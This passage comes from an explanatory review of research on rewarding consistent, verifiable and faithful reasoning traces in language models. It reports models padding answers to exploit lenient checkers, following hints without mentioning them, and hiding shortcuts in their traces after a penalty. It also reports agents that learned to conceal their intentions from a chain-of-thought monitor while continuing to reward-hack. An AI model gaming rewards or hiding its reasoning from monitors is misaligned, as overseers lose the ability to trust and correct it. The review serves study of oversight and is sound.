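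The sample is too small to settle much. The difference between 22% and 40% is 10 valid traces against 18, which could be chance. The gap between 22% and 60% is harder to attribute to chance, but it compares two models that Palandye and colleagues trained only once each. In the same sample, the process-only model had the lowest share of steps that matched the reference, even though its training rewarded that share, and this result is unexplained.

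Even if the measurement were reliable, this would not reward validity. The comparison appears to use numerical results. If so, trace C scores 100% because its only step matches the 16 in the reference solution. A valid solution that takes a different route might not match the reference solution until its last line.

### Consistent premises and entailed conclusions

A formal solver can check the inference itself. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, have a model write each step in three parts: the premises it uses, any background knowledge, and a conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into formal logic, and a solver called Z3 tests them. If Φ stands for the premises and background knowledge, and q for the conclusion, the score is

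λ · R_fidelity + (1 − λ) · R_verify.

- **R_fidelity** is 1 if the premises come from the question or from earlier verified steps, any added background knowledge is acceptable, and the statements in Φ can all be true together. Otherwise it is 0.
- **R_verify** is 1 if the solver proves that Φ entails q. It is 0 if Φ entails *not*-q or if the translation is unusable.

The first term tests whether the premises are grounded and consistent, and the second whether the inference is valid. A step can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a question states that if the shop is open, the light is on, and that the light is on. The model concludes that the shop is open. There are four possible situations:

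| Shop open? | Light on? | "If open, then light on" | "The light is on" | Conclusion: "The shop is open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true | true |
| yes | no | false | false | true |
| no | yes | true | true | false |
| no | no | true | false | false |

Both premises are given, and both are true in the first row, so R_fidelity is 1. But both are also true in the third row, where the light is on but the shop is closed. The conclusion is false in that row, so the premises don't entail it. If the second premise were "the light is off", only the last row would fit both premises, and the solver would accept the conclusion that the shop is closed.

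The invalid step might still get part of the second reward. Hu and colleagues give a fraction α of it to steps that the solver can neither prove nor refute, because some valid steps may be too hard for the solver. The shop example seems to be such a step, since its premises prove neither that the shop is open nor that it is closed. With λ at 0.5, the step would score 0.5 + 0.5α. A step needs 0.8 to pass, so this one would pass if α were at least 0.6.

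Hu and colleagues first used the score to guide a model while it wrote. If a step scored too low, the model received an error report and retried up to twice. If every attempt scored too low, they kept the best one. They tested each term separately on SARA, a set of questions about tax law. The table shows accuracy and the share of steps that the solver could not verify.

| Score used | GPT-4o-mini: accuracy | Unverified steps | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Unverified steps |
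|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 32.6% | 52.9% | 39.1% |
| Fidelity only | 71.0% | 37.2% | 64.0% | 48.8% |
| Verification only | 73.2% | 15.8% | 62.5% | 7.9% |
| Both | 73.2% | 10.8% | 63.6% | 9.9% |

Checking that the premises were grounded and consistent raised accuracy by about 11 points in both models, nearly as much as checking entailment did. But the solver could verify fewer of the resulting steps than it could with no checks. This is the most direct evidence here that selecting for consistency can improve answers without making the steps more valid. The large drops in the last two rows are weaker evidence, because the same solver selected and graded the steps.

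Across eight benchmarks, the full method raised the average accuracy of all seven models by 0.2 to 7.8 points and reduced the share of unverified steps. The gains were largest for GPT-4o-mini and smallest for a lightweight Gemini 2.5 model, which was already the most accurate.

### Training on verified traces

None of this changed the models' weights. Hu and colleagues then trained three models to imitate about 6,000 solver-checked traces. Many of these contain a wrong step, a special marker that means "go back", and the corrected step. The results below are averages of the published benchmark results, weighted by number of questions.

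| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Unverified steps before | Unverified steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 68.1% | 41.7% | 44.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.6% | 63.1% | 37.9% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% | 71.2% | 47.4% | 46.7% |

The models gave more right answers, but the solver could not verify a larger share of their steps than before. Qwen improved slightly, but only because of one benchmark on which the untrained model had written no steps, which counted as 100% unverified. Hu and colleagues conclude that some of the ability to verify steps carried over, because a different measure improved. But that measure multiplies each right answer by its share of verified steps, so it can rise just because the model gives more right answers.

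Some of the unverified steps might be mistakes that the models had learned to write and then retract. Such mistakes are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Qwen's share of unverified steps was higher when Hu and colleagues trained it without any retracted steps.

SARA is the best test of transfer, because none of the training data came from it. Llama's accuracy on SARA rose by 10 points and Qwen's by 1, while Mistral's fell by 8. The share of unverified steps fell by 7 points for Qwen and changed by less than 2 points for the others.

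### Rewarding formal proofs

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a proof checker during reinforcement learning. In each problem, the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises, and it writes a separate line of reasoning for each possibility. The reasoning for "true" includes a Lean proof of the statement, and the reasoning for "false" includes a Lean proof of its negation. The reasoning for "unknown" has no proof, because failing to find one does not show that none exists. The model then gives its answer.

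The whole response earns a reward for the right answer and a correct format. Each line of reasoning also earns its own reward,

λ_p · R_path + λ_v · R_ver + λ_c · R_cons,

which affects only the tokens in that part of the response. R_path is 1 if the verdict on that possibility is right, and R_ver is 1 if Lean accepts the proof. R_cons is 1 if the verdict, the outcome of the proof and the final answer agree. Suppose a statement is true, and the model says so but supports it with a broken proof. It earns R_path but neither of the other two, whereas an ordinary answer reward would treat it as a complete success.

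With a limited number of proof repairs allowed at test time, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 96.5% for Qwen3-8B (1.8 points above the best rival method for that model), 90.4% for Qwen3-4B (6.4 points above) and 67.4% for Llama-3.1-8B (5.0 points above). Chen and colleagues also measured how much each part of the method contributed for Qwen3-8B.

| Setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Problem in ordinary language, no training | 80.7% |
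| Problem translated into Lean, no training | 90.0% |
| Translated, trained on random rewards | 91.9% |
| Translated, trained on answers and format | 92.7% |
| Translated, trained with the separate rewards as well | 93.7% |
| The same, with proof repair at test time | 96.5% |

More than half of the total gain came from translating the problem before giving it to the model. The separate rewards added only 1 point over training on answers and format, and random rewards did nearly as well as real ones. Still, the separate rewards clearly influence the model, since accuracy fell to 72.8% when Chen and colleagues swapped the rewards for the "true" and "false" reasoning.

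Accuracy doesn't show whether the written reasoning became more valid. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their checks "do not independently verify every natural-language reasoning step". A model could write a poor argument in English beside a sound Lean proof and still get every reward.

The evidence on transfer is limited, because all six benchmarks supplied both training and test questions. On a separate test set divided into eight levels of complexity, VeriLogic was best or tied for best at every level, though its accuracy also fell as problems became more complex. When the models had to answer without writing any reasoning, VeriLogic's average lead over the best alternative was less than 1 point.

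### From language to logic

A prover checks a formal translation of a problem, so it can miss errors in the translation. If a translator turns "pens cost 4 pounds for 3" into "each pen costs 4 pounds", the prover will accept trace B's 48 pounds. Chen and colleagues say that an accepted proof does not establish that the translation is faithful. In LogicTrack, GPT-4o-mini both translates the premises and judges whether they are grounded, so it may miss its own misreading.

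Bad translations can also make valid steps look invalid. The Gemini model correctly answered 99% of the questions in ProntoQA, a set of simple artificial deductions, but the solver failed to verify 64% of its steps. Some of the steps may have been faulty, but a rate that high on such easy problems suggests that many failures came from the translation or unstated premises.

Chen and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by keeping a question for training or testing only if its translation passed Lean's checks. For true and false statements, they also required a working proof. The reported accuracy therefore applies to problems that a formal system can already handle.

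Most medical and legal questions don't come in that form, which is why Lin and colleagues checked only for agreement. They also tried using their 7-billion-parameter judge to look for any error in the trace. Training this way made 51.1% of answers both right and consistent, no better than the 51.4% from training on answers alone. A learned process reward model is another option, but it has the weaknesses described earlier.

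### Training against a faulty checker

To find out how a checker's mistakes affect training, researchers need a task in which they can calculate the true score of every explanation. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task built from access rules, programs that allow or block a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, with 124,416 possible combinations. A model has to identify which features explain a decision.

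A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing them settles the decision whatever the others are. It is minimal if dropping any one of them would make it insufficient. A program can find every minimal sufficient reason by trying all the combinations. The exact reward combines precision P, the share of cited features that are relevant, with recall R, the share of a minimal reason that the model cites:

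2PR / (P + R),

less penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

If three features determine a decision and the model cites exactly those, its explanation scores 1. If it cites eight features, including those three, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and the score is about 0.55. A checker that tests only whether the cited features are sufficient would give both explanations full marks.

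Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against the exact checker and several flawed ones. The table shows the exact score on 96 test cases. Where an entry has two numbers, they come from two training runs.

| Checker used in training | Exact score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.731 |
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
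| Decision only | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| One access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.865 |

The exact reward improved the model's reasons on access rules that it had not seen in training. A reward for the decision alone did not, because the model already got nearly every decision right. In 137 of the 150 training steps, all its samples earned the same reward, so there was no update. This is a clearer case for process rewards than the GSM8K comparison, because here a program can identify exactly which reasons are relevant.

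The checkers that were too lenient led the model to pad its explanations. In the first sufficiency run, the sufficiency checker's score reached 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667, and the model cited more and more features. The recall checker, which also does not penalize irrelevant features, had the same effect.

Arunkumar and colleagues say that random misreading, which on average made the checker too strict, only "dilutes" learning. The result at a 5% error rate fits that claim, but at 15% and 30% the model ended below its starting point, about as low as after training with the generous checkers. Those checkers were very noisy, since with ten features even a 15% error rate corrupts about 80% of explanations. After adjusting for how often each checker ranked explanations wrongly and how many steps produced an update, Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that generous checkers did 2.3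 times as much damage as strict ones.

The experiment is small, and that estimate is uncertain. Most of the flawed checkers had only one or two runs, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with different software, the ratio was 3.2, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5. The sufficiency checker again did worse than the exact one in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.2. The task also involves citing relevant facts rather than drawing a chain of inferences, so padding an explanation is closer to adding useless true statements to a proof than to making an invalid step.

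In an experiment on GSM8K that Arunkumar and colleagues cite, the opposite happened: wrongly rejected answers did more harm than wrongly accepted ones. The errors in that experiment were random, so the model had no pattern to exploit, whereas the sufficiency checker made the same mistake every time, which a model could learn to rely on. Wilson and colleagues saw a similar contrast between flipping rewards at random and flipping them according to the length of the answer.

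Developers can look for such patterns before training. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each checker pairs of explanations with known scores and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The decision-only checker did so about half the time, no better than guessing, and the sufficiency checker did so 21% of the time. The language model did so 9% of the time and was safe to train against in its single run. This audit requires some explanations whose true quality is already known, and these are much harder to get for legal arguments than for access rules.

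## Does a consistent trace show how the model reached its answer?

A program that accepts every step of a reasoning trace has checked only the text, not the computation behind the answer. Traces A and D have the same words, so a reward for valid steps would score them equally, even though the answer of the model that wrote D was already fixed at 16 before it wrote the first step.

People who call a trace interpretable can mean three different things:

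- **Readable**: a person can follow it without much effort.
- **Checkable**: an outsider can work out which answer the steps support, and ideally whether each step is right.
- **Faithful**: it reflects the process that produced the answer.

A coherent trace is easier to follow and check than one that contradicts itself. Coherence is much weaker evidence that the trace is faithful, meaning that it shows how the model reached its answer, because a model can write a coherent trace for an answer it reached in some other way.

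### What tests of faithfulness measure

Most tests of faithfulness change the question or the trace and record whether the answer changes. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs agree with one another. They call this self-consistency, using the term more broadly than for agreement among sampled answers. The outputs could match even if the model used one part of its network to answer and another to explain, so agreement is "necessary, but not sufficient" for faithfulness.

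Researchers ran eight existing tests on 11 open models across five tasks. The table shows how often traces passed five of these tests on one task, in which the model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Change | A trace passes if | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B Chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a wrong answer | the answer stays the same or the trace mentions the suggestion | 1% | 38% | 100% |
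| Cut the trace short | the answer changes | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Replace the trace with dots | the answer changes | 57% | 27% | 0% |
| Insert a mistake | the answer changes | 58% | 18% | 0% |
| Reword the start of the trace | the answer stays the same | 47% | 71% | 100% |

GPT-2 gave the same answers despite the changes, so it passed the two tests that reward a stable answer and failed the three that require a different one. If all five tests measured the same property, their results would not disagree like this. Some of them may still measure faithfulness, but the three models were poor subjects because, with traces, they were right 32 to 38% of the time on a task where guessing scores 33%. If a model is guessing, there is little reasoning for its trace to reflect.

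Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure of their own that needs no specially edited questions. They hide different combinations of the question's tokens and estimate how much each token contributes to the answer and, separately, to the explanation. If aⱼ and eⱼ are the two contributions of token j, the measure is

Σ aⱼeⱼ / √(Σ aⱼ² × Σ eⱼ²).

The score is 1 when the answer and the explanation depend on the parts of the question in the same proportions. If the answer to the pens problem depends equally on the 4 and the 12, and the explanation depends equally on the 4 and the 3, the score is 0.5.

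They acknowledge that this is also a measure of consistency. A model could add the 4 and the 12, write an explanation that multiplies them, and still score 1. On a common-sense test with two possible answers per question, GPT-2's traces scored 0.35, the highest of the 11 models, although only 49% of its answers were right.

The objection is strongest for explanations that a model writes after its answer. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, and the model reads it back, so it can influence the answer. If corrupting the trace changes the answer, researchers learn something about the process, even though they recorded only outputs.

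But this shows only that the trace influences the answer. The small maze models did better after writing search records for the wrong maze, so a trace can improve an answer without describing how the model found it. A lack of influence is also ambiguous. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model may not need its trace to answer the question, and could then ignore a mistake in the trace and still be right.

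They suggest that future work examine the network's internal computation. Zhao and colleagues did this for single steps using attribution graphs. A test of faithfulness would also have to compare the computation with what the model wrote about it.

### Hints that models don't mention

In the first test in the table, Turpin and colleagues (2023) either added a remark suggesting an answer to the question or showed the model examples in which the right answer was always option A. If this changed the model's answer and the trace did not mention the remark or the pattern, they counted the trace as unfaithful.

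A model can pass by disclosing the hint or by not reacting to it, and the pass rate includes both. GPT-2 passed every time without disclosing anything. Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model may not recognise what has influenced its answer, in which case we should not expect the model to report it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, studied cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Of two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Training on correct answers made such mentions more common at first, but the rate levelled off well below 100%.

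A model can follow a hint without disclosing it and still write a consistent trace. Suppose the pens question ends with "A teacher suggests 48 pounds", and the model follows the suggestion. It might write trace B, which contains no contradiction and supports the answer of 48. In a more faithful trace, the model would calculate 16 and then state that it is going with the teacher's figure. A judge that rewards agreement between trace and answer might penalise the more faithful trace, because the calculation gives 16 but the final answer is 48.

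### Causal importance and sufficiency

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) separately measures whether a model depends on its trace and whether an outsider can follow it.

*Causal importance* is the average shift in the final answer's probability when researchers cut the trace short. For a trace of T tokens, let pₖ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after reading only the first k tokens. The formula is

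(1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where the sum runs over every k from 1 to T. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 if they are equal and 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose a trace has ten tokens and the probability of its answer is 50% for the first five and 100% after that. JS(0.5, 1) is about 0.31, so causal importance is about 0.16. If the answer has zero probability until the tenth token, causal importance is 0.9. For trace D, where the model's answer is fixed at 16 from the start, it is 0. The measure can therefore distinguish D from a copy of trace A that the answer actually depended on, which no reader could do.

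*Sufficiency* is whether a second model gets the same answer from the trace with and without the question. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace, then tell GPT-4o-mini to follow the remaining steps exactly. If q is the question, t′ is the trace without its answer and ŷ is the second model's answer, then

sufficiency = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise.

A vague trace such as "work out the price per group, then multiply" would score 0 if the second model can find the answer only when it has the question.

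A sufficient trace can still be invalid. Without its total, trace C is "12 + 4 =", and anyone who follows it exactly gets 16 whether or not they have seen the question. Trace B leads to 48 in the same way. All four pens traces are therefore sufficient. The instruction to follow the trace without deviation is a sensible way to test whether the trace is complete, but it does not allow the second model to object to a bad step. Yu and colleagues call the measure "permissive" because a trace can pass without every necessary step.

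### What answer rewards do to the trace

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles whose answers a program can score. The tasks included small sudokus, letter counting and matrix rotation. They rewarded the model only for its answer.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. Developers therefore can't count on answer rewards to make traces more informative, but since each measure fell on slightly less than half of the tasks, the results don't show that these rewards usually damage traces. Measures that started high on a task tended to end high, with a rank correlation between starting and ending values of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency.

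The most extreme case came from a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle. By the end of training, its whole trace was "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

Low causal importance could mean that the model doesn't need a trace for the task. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained other models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answers were about 5 points more accurate on average than answers after a trace. On tasks where at least one measure was high, answers after a trace were 18 points more accurate. So the traces with low scores seem to have contributed nothing to accuracy. They could still describe the model's process correctly, because a model could solve a puzzle internally and then write an accurate account of how it did so.

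Among the puzzles, causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only on those where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Both also rose on the hardest level of MATH, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues suggest that success on harder problems requires better intermediate reasoning. When a model can learn a task without using its trace, rewarding the answer doesn't train it to write a useful one.

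Model size affected the two measures differently. With Qwen2.5-7B, sufficiency generally rose during training, but causal importance still ended near 0 on some tasks. Larger models may write traces that outsiders can follow more easily, but depend on them no more than smaller models do.

Causal importance also conflicts with one way of rewarding consistency. The CoVo method gives a high reward to traces that favour their final answer from an early point. Trace D would get the maximum for this, although its causal importance is 0. A trace that reaches its answer only in the last step has high causal importance, but its CoVo score is low if a rival answer was ahead until then. Both measures can be high if the right answer leads from the start and the steps make it much more probable. But a reward for settling early also favours traces that the model hardly needed. Zhang and colleagues found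 that traces that settle early are more often correct, but this doesn't show that the model needed them, because models may settle early on the problems they find easy.

### Raising both measures

Yu and colleagues then picked eight tasks on which both measures had ended close to 0. They first trained the model to imitate a few traces by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, without training it on the answers, and then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows the approximate scores afterward.

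| Traces imitated first | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without imitation to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Sufficiency rose partly because the model was imitating text designed to pass this kind of test. The researchers had asked o3-mini to write for a student and to make sure that a verifier could reach the same answer. This explanation applies less to causal importance, which depends on what the trained model does with its own steps.

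The other remedy uses no expert traces. It adds one of the measures to the reward:

R = R_outcome + α × sufficiency, or R = R_outcome + β × causal importance.

With its weight (α or β) set to 1, each added reward raised its own measure and generally the other too. Accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone. On tasks where the model's accuracy had started near zero, it did not reliably improve, since these rewards carry no information about how to solve a task. Yu and colleagues repeated the causal-importance training with three more random seeds, but did not repeat the sufficiency training because of the cost of calling GPT-4o-mini.

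A model could raise its sufficiency by copying the question into its trace. To check for this, the researchers also deleted paraphrases of the question before the second model read the trace, and sufficiency still improved.

Causal importance has a different weakness. Its formula would give a score close to 1 to a trace that argues for 48 pounds until its last line and then switches to 16, but a lower score to one that derives 16 halfway through. The published results give some reason to think that the model did not rely on tricks like this. After training with either reward, a larger share of traces contained concrete intermediate steps and explicit calculations, according to GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini checked only whether the calculations were present, not whether they were right, so the results don't show whether more of the traces were valid.

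### Readable traces and useful traces

The traces that help a model most may not be the ones that people find clearest. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about events that overlap in time. Each question came with a passage containing the facts needed to answer it. They compared four kinds of training text:

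- **Raw traces** by DeepSeek-R1, from questions it had answered correctly.
- **Summaries** of those traces by GPT-4o-mini, in under 100 words.
- **Explanations** of the answer, which GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the raw trace.
- **Correct traces** that an algorithm assembled from the relevant facts in the passage.

Raw traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, all but Qwen3-8B. The algorithm's correct traces gave the lowest accuracy of the four kinds of trace.

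The researchers then asked 25 people to rate each kind of text, with each person rating five examples on a five-point scale. The paper calls the ratings in the table medians, but they are probably averages, because the median of 125 whole-number ratings would be a whole number.

| Text | "I could follow each step" | No major gaps | Mentally demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw traces | 3.46 | 3.33 | 4.65 |
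| Summaries | 4.54 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations | 4.28 | 4.26 | 2.92 |
| Correct traces | 4.84 | 4.72 | 2.31 |

People ranked the four kinds of text in almost the reverse of the models' order. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces to improve performance and produce explanations for users separately. One experiment on short factual questions is weak evidence for such a general rule. The four kinds of text also differ in several ways, so the raw traces' advantage may come from their length or repeated checking rather than from whatever makes them hard to read. Still, the study is evidence against the assumption that text that is clearer to people, or more correct, must also be better for training.

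The ratings suggest that readers can't judge whether a text shows how a model reached its answer. Participants also rated whether the text helped them understand why the model had reached its conclusion. The correct traces scored 4.86, although an algorithm had written them and they didn't record any model's reasoning. The summaries scored 4.53 and the explanations 4.29, although GPT-4o-mini had written both, not DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, the only text that came from the model in question, scored lowest.

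The study has a category called faithfulness, but its two items cover coherence (whether the reasoning has gaps) and groundedness (whether it fits the facts in the passage). A reader can judge both from the text alone, so they can't show whether the model used the steps to reach its answer.

### Penalising what a model writes

Developers can directly reward reasoning traces for looking good. An accident at Google gives some evidence of what this does. In one training run, a penalty meant for shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, also applied to the model's reasoning trace.

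Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures measure different things, and the 61% fall is easy to misread. If signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, a model that took 100 shortcuts at the start would take 126 at the end.

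| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The model would have mentioned only about 10% fewer shortcuts, but it would have taken four times as many without mentioning them. A developer who monitored training by counting suspicious words would have seen the count fall by more than half and might have concluded that the problem was going away.

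Google also looked at a comparable run in which the process that set the reward no longer had access to the traces. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty on the trace probably caused the change, not training in general. The run was small and was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

A model can satisfy a reward for coherence, or for agreement between trace and answer, by leaving out whatever doesn't fit, much as it can avoid a penalty for mentioning shortcuts by not mentioning them. An admitted shortcut often looks like a flaw in an argument, because the trace stops deriving the answer and gives some other reason for it. Rewarding causal importance carries less of this risk, since the reward is computed from the trace's effect on the model's answer and no judge evaluates the wording.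 The sufficiency reward does use a reader, but that reader looks for missing steps, not objectionable ones. Yu and colleagues' puzzles contained no planted hints, so their results don't show whether either reward makes a model more open about what influenced it.

### Why overseers still read traces

Traces can still be useful for oversight. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports an experiment in which one language model monitored another, o3-mini, on programming tasks. Reading o3-mini's traces could be "far more effective" at catching reward hacking than looking only at its actions and outputs. GPT-4o worked well as the monitor even though it was weaker than o3-mini.

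This kind of monitor can be useful even if some traces are unfaithful. If a model writes that it will special-case the tests instead of fixing the program, a developer can check the code. But a clean trace doesn't prove that the model took no shortcut. In Google's run, a perfect reader of the traces could have caught about 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end, even after the accidental penalty.

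Traces may also be most informative where the stakes are high, because a network performs a limited amount of computation for each token, and a model that plans something complicated may have to write part of the plan down. A model can follow a hint that names the answer without planning or mentioning the hint. This might help to explain why the models in Chen and colleagues' experiments mentioned a minority of hints, while the model in Google's run at first mentioned nearly nine shortcuts in ten. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different models and different ways of detecting disclosure. Yu and colleagues' results fit the same idea, since causal importance rose on hard mathematics and stayed near 0 on many puzzles that models could learn to answer directly.

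The OpenAI researchers also tried using their monitor as part of the training reward. A small amount of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but with too much, they learned to write traces that hid their intentions while they continued to hack. Anyone who wants to rely on traces therefore has a reason not to train on what a monitor finds in them.

Two things could weaken the case even if developers follow that advice. The first is that some models can control what they write in their traces. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a benchmark of this ability than any current model, and that Google's models generally score higher than OpenAI's. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A model's control over its trace removes one reason to think it couldn't conceal anything, but doesn't show that it does.

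The other is a change in how models compute. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses *recurrent depth*. This technique passes a model's internal state through the same layers several times, which lets the model do more work before it writes each token. Mowshowitz (2026), in *anthropic has some alignment problems*, notes that this can interfere with the faithfulness of traces, but that, according to the original report, the problem has not appeared in Astra. If a model of this kind came to need fewer written steps, the causal importance of its trace on hard problems should fall, and developers could detect that even if the trace remained as coherent as before.

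## Does rewarding consistency make a model more robust?

Advocates of consistency training also expect it to make models more robust, whether or not anyone reads the traces. "Robust" can refer to at least four abilities:

- **Stability**: the model gives the same answer when someone rewords the question.
- **Sensitivity**: the model changes its answer when the problem itself changes.
- **Resistance**: the model keeps a right answer, or a justified refusal, when the prompt contains a misleading hint or an attempt at manipulation.
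- **Transfer**: the model stays accurate on kinds of problem it did not train on.

Rewarding identical answers favours stability but can reduce sensitivity. The table shows how four models would answer the pens problem if each always used one method.

| Method | 12 pens | 12 pens, reworded | 6 pens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups the pens (trace A) | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Misreads the price (trace B) | 48 | 48 | 24 |
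| Adds the two numbers (trace C) | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Always answers 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

All four are perfectly stable, but only the model that groups the pens is right every time.

### What agreement guarantees

Suppose a model answers two versions of each question, both with the same right answer, and its two answers are identical with probability c. Identical answers are either both right or both wrong. The model can therefore be right on only one version when its answers differ, which happens with probability 1 − c. If a₁ and a₂ are its accuracies on the two versions, then

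a₁ − a₂ = P(only the first is right) − P(only the second is right).

These two probabilities add up to at most 1 − c, so

|a₁ − a₂| ≤ 1 − c.

If a model gives the same answer to the original and reworded versions of 95% of questions, its accuracies on the two versions can differ by at most 5 percentage points. A model that gets 80% of the originals right would then get between 75% and 85% of the reworded versions right, and one that gets 20% right would get between 15% and 25%. Agreement does not determine how high or low the accuracies are, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to both versions of every question has perfect agreement (c = 1) and zero accuracy.

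Accuracy produces agreement between a model's answers. If a model answers each of two versions of a question correctly with probability a, it answers both correctly with probability at least 2a − 1, so 95% accuracy guarantees at least 90% agreement. A model that becomes more accurate for any reason will therefore tend to look more consistent too.

If the two versions have different right answers, identical answers can't both be right, and the bound becomes

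a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 − c.

A model that gives identical answers to 95% of such pairs can't average more than 52.5% accuracy.

### The case for a single objective

In their position paper, Pres and colleagues make the strongest case for consistency across inputs. Developers usually score one answer at a time, which can hide failures. Suppose one user suggests that the food additive MSG is harmful, and the model agrees that people should not eat too much of it. Another user suggests that MSG is safe, and the model agrees that it is totally safe. Each reply might pass on its own, but together they reveal *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user.

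They express many such failures in one formula:

φ = 1[R(x₁, …, xₙ) → S(y₁, …, yₙ)] − 1.

R is a relation between the inputs, and S is the relation that should then hold between the outputs. The score φ is −1 if R holds and S does not, and 0 otherwise. A developer can add the average of φ, multiplied by a weight, to the usual training objective. For sycophancy, R holds when two prompts contain the same question but reveal different opinions, and S holds when the answers are equivalent. The same formula can also score resistance to adversarial prompts and coherence between factual claims.

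The formula can also require answers to change. In the pens problem, R could be "the second question asks for twice as many pens" and S "the second answer is twice the first". This rule catches the model that adds the numbers and the one that always answers 16. But the model that misreads the price passes, and so does a model that answers 0 to everything, because twice 0 is 0. Majority-vote training has produced models that give the same answer to every question.

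Pres and colleagues address the objection that their proposal only moves the difficulty to the choice of φ. They reply that judging whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing a consistent answer, and that current models can act as judges. But their own rule for factual coherence suggests that φ can still be chosen badly. The rule requires a model to give opposite verdicts on two contradictory statements. "12 pens cost 48 pounds" and "12 pens cost 12 pounds" can't both be true, but both are false, so the rule would penalise a model that correctly rejects both. A better rule would only forbid accepting both.

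They concede that a model could satisfy φ by being so cautious that it never says anything it might contradict. To prevent this, they propose combining the objective with ordinary training for helpful, specific answers, or applying it afterwards while limiting how far the model drifts. They also accept that consistency could make a model too rigid where context matters, and call this an open empirical question. They answer the objection that scale has often made hand-designed structure obsolete by saying that their constraints apply to a model's behaviour and do not restrict its architecture.

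A more speculative objection is that rewarding a model for being consistent everywhere might lead it to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when someone is testing it. Pres and colleagues say that tests for deception remain essential, but they expect a model that reliably describes its own behaviour to be easier to oversee.

*Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* (2026), which Pres also co-wrote, argues that a model may depart from moral consistency when it has recognisable reasons and is transparent about them. Neither paper argues that models should be perfectly consistent.

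### Training models to ignore misleading additions

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a simple way to train for resistance:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and save its response.
2. Add a remark to the question that suggests a randomly chosen answer.
3. Train the model to give the saved response to the question with the remark.

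This training doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. If the saved response is trace A, the model learns to answer 16 even when a user suggests 48, and if it is trace B, the model learns to answer 48 even when a user suggests 16.

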